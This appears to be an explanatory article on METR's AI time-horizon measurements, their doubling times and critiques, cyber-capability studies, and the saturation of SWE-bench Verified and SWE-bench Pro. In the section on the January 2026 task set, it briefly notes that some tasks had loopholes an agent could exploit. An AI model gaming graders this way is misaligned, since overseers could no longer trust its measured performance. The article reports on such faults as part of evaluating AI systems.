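The horizons apply mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can grade. None of the tasks in the March 2025 paper requires a mouse or cooperation with other people. AI can struggle with some things that take people seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, and easily do others that would take people a very long time. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a one-hour horizon on software tasks might have a horizon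 of only a few minutes in another field.

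## Time horizons and doubling times from March 2025 to mid-2026

After the March 2025 paper, METR kept measuring new models the same way. The longest 50% time horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. It then exceeded the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably.

The table shows models that held the record when METR tested them. TH1 is the set of 170 tasks from the March 2025 paper, and TH1.1 is a larger set that METR introduced in January 2026. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

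| Model | Released | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | 80% horizon, TH1 | 80% horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | 1 min | 37 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) | 15 min | 10 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 21 min | 24 min |
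| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 27 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 27 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | 11 h 59 min (first put at 14.5 h, 6 to 98 h) | Not measured | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not measured | At least 16 h | Not measured | 3 h 6 min |

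The TH1.1 figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected a modelling mistake in March. The figures for the last two models include the correction.

### How the readings moved

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that the news site Aigazine gives as six to nearly 98 hours. The correction lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. The table's figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so it is fairer to compare it with the original 14.5 hours, which is 2.7 times as long. The LessWrong user tdko, who posted METR's results there as they came out, thought the increase was probably noise, because GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly below its predecessor GPT-5.2 at the same time.

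Estimates for the same model also changed whenever METR recalculated them. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and raised this to 3 hours 34 minutes with the new tasks. The new figure lies inside the old confidence interval, but a reader who compared GPT-5's first estimate with a later model's TH1.1 estimate would exaggerate the progress between the two models.

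Many releases did not set a record. Claude Opus 4, released a month after o3, had a slightly shorter horizon, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 39 minutes in mid-2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reached 58 minutes in November 2025, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months earlier. METR skipped some releases. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

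The 80% horizons rose less evenly. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but both models had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that Opus 4.5's advantage lay mainly in longer tasks. That conclusion may have relied too much on one uncertain estimate, because the 95% interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5 also had the longer 80% horizon, at 42 minutes compared with GPT-5's 32.

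The required reliability can change which model looks better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from March 2026, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes, about half that of Claude Opus 4.6. But its 80% horizon was longer, at 1 hour 30 minutes compared with 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6.

### The larger task set of January 2026

METR built TH1.1 because the models it tested were failing fewer and fewer of its existing tasks. TH1.1 added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original paper. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that an agent could exploit.

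The additional long tasks narrowed the margins of error. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The times for the other 26 are estimates, so measurements of the longest horizons depend heavily on judgments about how long the work would take.

METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). To measure the effect, METR ran three models on the new tasks with both. The time horizons with Vivaria and Inspect were 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The changes in the table therefore come mostly from the new tasks and from chance.

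### Doubling every seven months or every four

METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, then fitted new trends. The table gives the doubling time of the best models' 50% horizon and the yearly growth it implies. A doubling time of d days implies a yearly growth factor of 2^(365/d), so 131 days gives 2^2.79, or 6.9.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, TH1 | Growth per year | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year |
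|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was a fifth shorter, but the trend since 2019 did not change. Both results are possible because the longer trend includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest, using their old horizons in both versions.

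GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, so the rise to Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1 took about 13.1 doublings. Using the TH1.1 figure of 5 hours 20 minutes adds 0.15 of a doubling, or about 1%. The rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 took 5.7 doublings on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1, about 13% more, because the new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised Opus 4.5's.

Growth was also slower in the early years. From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, released in March 2022, the horizon rose from 2 to 36 seconds, doubling about every nine months. A single trend line starting in 2019 averages this period with the faster one that followed. METR found the longer trend slightly less straight with the new figures.

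METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026. It was mostly measuring the same models on different tasks, and it thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the drop does not mean that models began to improve faster that month. The confidence intervals, 129 to 211 days for TH1 and 107 to 161 for TH1.1, overlap widely. The 131-day figure is the better estimate of growth since 2023 because it comes from more tasks with fewer known faults, but it is imprecise.

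Two models are enough for a rough check. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, in February 2026:

- The horizon grew by a factor of 720 / 4 = 180.
- Since 2 to the power of 7.5 is about 180, this is 7.5 doublings.
- The two releases were 35 months apart, and 35 / 7.5 = 4.7 months per doubling.

This is a little slower than METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months, because the calculation starts from GPT-4, an unusually strong model. The best models barely improved on its horizon until GPT-4o reached about 6 minutes in May 2024. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 120-fold in 21 months, doubling every three months, which is close to METR's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024.

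Forecasts therefore depend heavily on the starting year. After a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 43 hours at the rate since 2019, 83 hours at the rate since 2023 and over 200 hours at the rate since 2024.

Some doublings may also be easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

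The best models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2024, as time horizons rose from 6 minutes for GPT-4o to 38 minutes for o1 in December. Part of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore reflect METR's tasks more than faster AI development. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. TH1.1 has few very long tasks, and METR notes that none takes people more than 30 hours. Beyond that point, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success.

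The longest tasks provide little information for distinguishing models with long horizons. In the formula from the March 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.6. At that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks and 41% of 30-hour tasks, while a model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed on 70% and 51%. METR could easily mistake one model for the other, because these rates differ by only about 10 percentage points and a success rate near 50% on 31 tasks can have a standard error of up to 9 points.

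Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" is thus better read as a lower limit than as a measurement. Its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is probably more reliable, because it lies well within the range of the tasks. That is about 300 times GPT-4's 37 seconds, or 8.2 doublings in 37 months, which is one every 4.5 months. This suggests that rapid growth continued into the spring of 2026, although the 50% horizon could no longer be measured precisely.

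Even the enlarged task set was nearly saturated before Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026. METR did not publish horizons from its next task set, TH2, until November 2026.

### Science questions, computer use and driving

All of these figures come from software and research tasks, which could be unusually easy for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares them with nine existing benchmarks in other fields. METR combined published scores with estimates of how long people need for each question or task, and did not run new tests.

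For many benchmarks, METR had only a model's overall score, which cannot determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so it assumed the average slope from its own tasks and found the horizon that would produce the published score. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. On METR's own tasks, this method usually gave horizons within 25% of those from the original method, and always within a factor of two.

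| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon of the best models, about March 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's tasks | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop software | WebArena, OSWorld | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driving data | Not comparable | About 20 months |

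Progress on METR's software tasks was therefore typical. Agents using a screen or a browser were about two years behind agents doing software tasks but improved at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap on OSWorld, but METR doubted that they explained the gap on WebArena, where agents can work from a page's text and code.

The time horizon of Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly. It doubled every 20 months, which is growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year, compared with a factor of four or more for a doubling time of six months or less. METR used a different method for driving, so only the growth rates are worth comparing.

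The estimates for other fields are rougher than those for METR's own tasks. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers, timed himself on a set of mathematics problems called MATH. For Mock AIME, which imitates a three-hour school competition, he estimated how test-takers should divide their time among the 15 questions. Many of the horizons also lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmark, so they depend on the assumed curve. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it acknowledged that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Benchmark tasks are also usually inexpensive to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on them. Nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are almost entirely missing from the benchmarks.

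In some fields, a time horizon makes little sense because longer tasks are not much harder for AI. On a test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but a question about a long film can still be a short task. METR also found no significant link between the price of a SWE-Lancer job and o1's chance of completing it, so a horizon measured in dollars would not work either.

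### Cybersecurity

Two groups later applied METR's method to hacking tasks, each using its own tasks and human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons for tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited agents to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time.

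In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster rate did not depend on a single strong result. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons on software tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. However, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend.

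Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten professional security experts for a similar study. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. METR's estimates for the same models on software tasks were 12 and 6.5 hours. The token limit may account for some of the gap, but both studies, like METR's, found that growth became faster in 2024 or later.

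AISI also tested agents on two simulated company networks, which require many connected steps and do not correspond to a specific time horizon. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the other network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them, so the results do not show how often such attacks would succeed against an actively defended company.

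## How much the time-horizon estimates depend on their assumptions

METR's estimate of a single model's time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but its estimate of the doubling time is more certain. It is harder to say whether human working time is a good measure of a task's difficulty for an AI agent, and outside critics have questioned how much METR's tasks reveal about real work.

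### Twelve hours, or seven

In March 2026, METR recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 using several methods. No model had a longer horizon at the time, so few of METR's tasks were hard enough to estimate it precisely, and the choice of method changed the estimate more than it did for other models.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First estimate, before METR corrected a mistake | About 14 h 30 min |
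| Corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, a form of regularization. This made success rates seem to fall more gradually than they did as tasks got longer. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20%.

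Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way, because the logistic formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail them. METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

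METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting a curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

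The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. If such errors have made the longest recorded times too long, the longest horizons are too long as well. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction reduced the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

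The private-task figure leaves out the 34 tasks that METR or others had published, including all five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were removed. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of them, training a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had never managed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up most of RE-Bench.

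A handful of tasks can therefore change a model's horizon by several hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its 228 tasks range from one second to 30 hours in length, so the few tasks of a given length may happen to suit a particular model. METR's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, which just includes the lowest figure in the table.

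Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. But Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. That is good evidence that it could do some day-long tasks, whatever its exact time horizon.

The 80% horizon is even more sensitive to the method. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's alternative curves instead gave longer 80% horizons. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa warned that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. METR fits the whole curve with two numbers, so a model that improves only on very long tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon.

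### Why the doubling time is more certain

If every task took people half as long as METR estimated, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only errors that affect some models more than others can change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. METR treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. ErnestScribbler instead accounted for the uncertainty in these estimates, which widened the confidence intervals on the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

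The reanalysis also included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Kwa agrees that they would increase the task lengths, but says METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would add about another 25%. These changes would partly offset the downward corrections in METR's March note, so it is unclear whether the published horizons are too long or too short overall.

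An error that grows with task length would be more serious. The rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 was about 7.5 doublings, one every 4.7 months. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two, but not the short ones, there would be 6.5 doublings, one every 5.4 months. The trend since 2019 would change less, because it covers about 13 doublings.

Nobody has ruled out such an error. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, and asked METR for the data. Kwa reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make the 2025 speedup in progress look larger or smaller than it was.

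The change of tasks in TH1.1 shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, a larger effect than any of ErnestScribbler's variations had.

The estimates also depend on how a horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But the new measure depends on how often people succeeded, and METR's bonuses encouraged them to drop difficult tasks. It can also grow very quickly without a large change in ability, because when the curves of success rate against task length have similar slopes for people and a model, a small improvement in the model moves their crossing point a long way.

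Even a reliable doubling time for past models leaves future progress uncertain. Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results. All four fit the past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasting model includes a number for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing that number alone moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding between 2028 and 2050.

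### Human time and difficulty for an AI

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes, so doubling the time horizon on METR's graph does not represent the same gain in ability at every point.

A new method replaces METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. On held-out tasks, it predicted success better on all 12 measures than a logistic curve with a shared slope. The improvement came mostly from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same success curves.

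Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting task difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where the number of minutes is misleading.

There may be other flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Cotra suggests one reason to expect a change, which is that a month-long software project usually splits into parts that people can work on separately, whereas an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide. An agent that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might then handle much larger projects by dividing them up.

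Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would give less weight to work that takes long only because there is a lot of it.

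### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work. The success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

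success rate = (1/2)^(t/h),

where t is the time the task takes a person and h is the half-life. For an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes:

- A two-hour task is two half-lives long, so the success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%.
- The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (1/2)^(t/60) = 0.8, which is 60 × 0.322, or about 19 minutes.

The 80% horizon should therefore always be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found a fairly close ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a quarter, but only a tenth for Opus 4.6. A 12-hour half-life predicts an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR estimated 1 hour 10 minutes. Some of METR's alternative curves double that estimate, which still leaves it well below the prediction.

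Gus Hamilton tested a more flexible model, the Weibull curve, in which the risk can change during a task. It replaces t/h in the formula with (t/h)^κ. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and appears to fall during the task if κ is less than 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values would mean for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

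| κ | 80% horizon | Success on a two-hour task | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 19 min | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 17 min | 27% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 9 min | 35% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 3 min | 41% | 22% |

In 2026, Ord accepted Hamilton's evidence and concluded that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. Hamilton's curves predict more success than the half-life model does on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and less on shorter ones.

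The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant-risk curve with METR's logistic curve on mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and similar horizons.

### Why METR's tasks cannot show how risk changes

Zhao argues that Hamilton's results do not show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent's risk is constant within each task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and 4 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% on one-hour tasks and 36% on two-hour tasks. Risk appears to fall sharply after the first hour because the agent has by then failed nearly all of the harder tasks, so most of the remaining successes are on the easier ones.

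In METR's data, tasks of the same length clearly differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted a task repeatedly, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's method would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure stays constant during each task and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, two successful runs of a one-hour task are just as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies that risk rises during a task, the opposite of what the Weibull curves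 seemed to show.

That conclusion also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, fell every time. Much of the drop seemed to come from longer lists in the prompt. METR's agents may behave differently, but its data cannot show whether they do, because METR records only whether a whole task succeeded.

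### Small errors and long horizons

A simple calculation shows how a small gain in accuracy can greatly lengthen a horizon. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a task made up of n independent steps, each with a probability ε of failing. The agent succeeds only if it gets every step right, so its success rate is (1 − ε)^n. For a required success rate q, the longest task has

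n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

steps, where log is the natural logarithm. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon.

| Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 | 223 |

If each step takes a person one minute, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the 50% horizon from just over an hour to about 11.5 hours. That is close to the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, although nobody has shown that their error rates changed this much. On a 10-step task, the same improvement would raise the success rate by less than 9 percentage points.

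Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on the user. A programmer who checks the agent's work every few hours mainly benefits from fewer errors in each stretch, and that benefit ends at 100% success. A programmer who wants to hand over longer and longer tasks keeps benefiting as the error rate falls.

Their calculation could also explain the exponential growth. Errors tend to fall by a fixed proportion each time developers multiply the computing power used in training, so if computing power grows exponentially, the horizon does too. But real agents can notice and correct mistakes, and Zhao's experiments suggest that the same step can become harder in a longer task. The formula shows that small improvements could be enough to produce exponential growth, but not that they caused METR's trend.

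### Outside critics and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* in January 2026 that METR's tasks are unrealistic. People often share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but that conclusion depends on the results carrying over to ordinary jobs.

In his note from the same month, Kwa responds to critics in general and concedes that METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Some jobs would need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating. He adds that doubling the horizon does not halve the remaining human work, because an agent that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways. He still defends the paper's main result, the long-run growth rate on software and research tasks.

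METR's other evidence was that horizons mostly grew at similar rates on benchmarks in other fields. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, Witkin argued that these benchmarks share the same weaknesses, such as guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and heavy training by AI companies. The later cybersecurity studies partly address the complaint about guessed times, because both involved human experts and found similar growth, but they don't address the one about training.

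The LessWrong user shash42 raised a related problem in *how to game the metr plot* (2025). TH1 had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, and their topics were public, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on a few kinds of task. Commenters replied that the exponential trend does not depend on one particular curve, but a better curve cannot correct for training aimed at the tasks. TH1.1 helps because it has more long tasks, though the RE-Bench results for Opus 4.6 show that a few tasks can still have a large effect on the estimate.

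Any task that a program can grade can also be used to train models, and AI companies train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do, which Kwa acknowledges is hard.

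## Saturated benchmarks and their replacements, 2025 to 2026

Scores on a task suite tend to rise until many of the tasks that agents still fail are faulty, and then a harder suite replaces it. Stanford HAI wrote in 2026 that models were taking only months to saturate tests meant to stay hard for years. METR's time-horizon tasks reached their limit that spring, and several well-known software and customer-service suites did around the same time.

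### The end of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 40 points between August 2024 and May 2025. It then rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI had picked problems that models often fail, but the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the total.

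The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accept only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, a user wants Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to read type hints. The hidden tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears in the developers' fix but not in the request, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. For example, a problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

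An agent can pass such tests if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new setting called "edit_only" that the problem description does not clearly specify. While working on it, the model recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the suite, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2 wrote the developers' exact fix for one issue when given a fragment of it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced an issue and its fix from the problem's ID alone. All three had evidently seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI gave examples but no count, so it is unclear how much memorization raised their scores.

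On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. Scores kept rising. Digital Applied (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June, and Steel.dev lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%.

A score of 95.5% leaves only about 23 problems unsolved, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 59 of the 82 that OpenAI had found flawed. The model may have memorized the fixes or predicted the developers' choices well, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged some sound problems to be flawed. In any case, the rise from 80% to 95% is weak evidence that models got better at repairing software.

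### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The data company Scale AI had released it in September 2025, with longer tasks that often involve adding a feature. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to CodingFleet, and some of the code is private.

Scale AI first reported scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the public projects in SWE-Bench Pro, when most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. On the private commercial code, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. The models may have done better on the public projects because they had seen them before, or the private tasks may be harder.

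Tight limits on each run also lowered the first scores. GPT-5 scored 36.3% in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* results with no cost cap and up to 250 turns, so at least some of the later rise on this suite did not require a better model.

The best score on the 731 public tasks reached 80.3% within eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this suite too, starting with an automated filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the suite.

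The programmer Simon Willison suggested that competition might explain the timing. OpenAI had just announced GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had an interest in discrediting the suite, but the engineers' reviews are still good evidence that many tasks are faulty.

By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to LLM Reference. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model passed at least three-quarters of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but the engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in only 9.4% of the suite. Scale AI's own leaderboard uses the same scaffold for every model. Its top score in September was much lower, at 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to Morph. The two scores come from different models, so the gap does not measure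 the effect of the scaffold.

### Terminal-Bench

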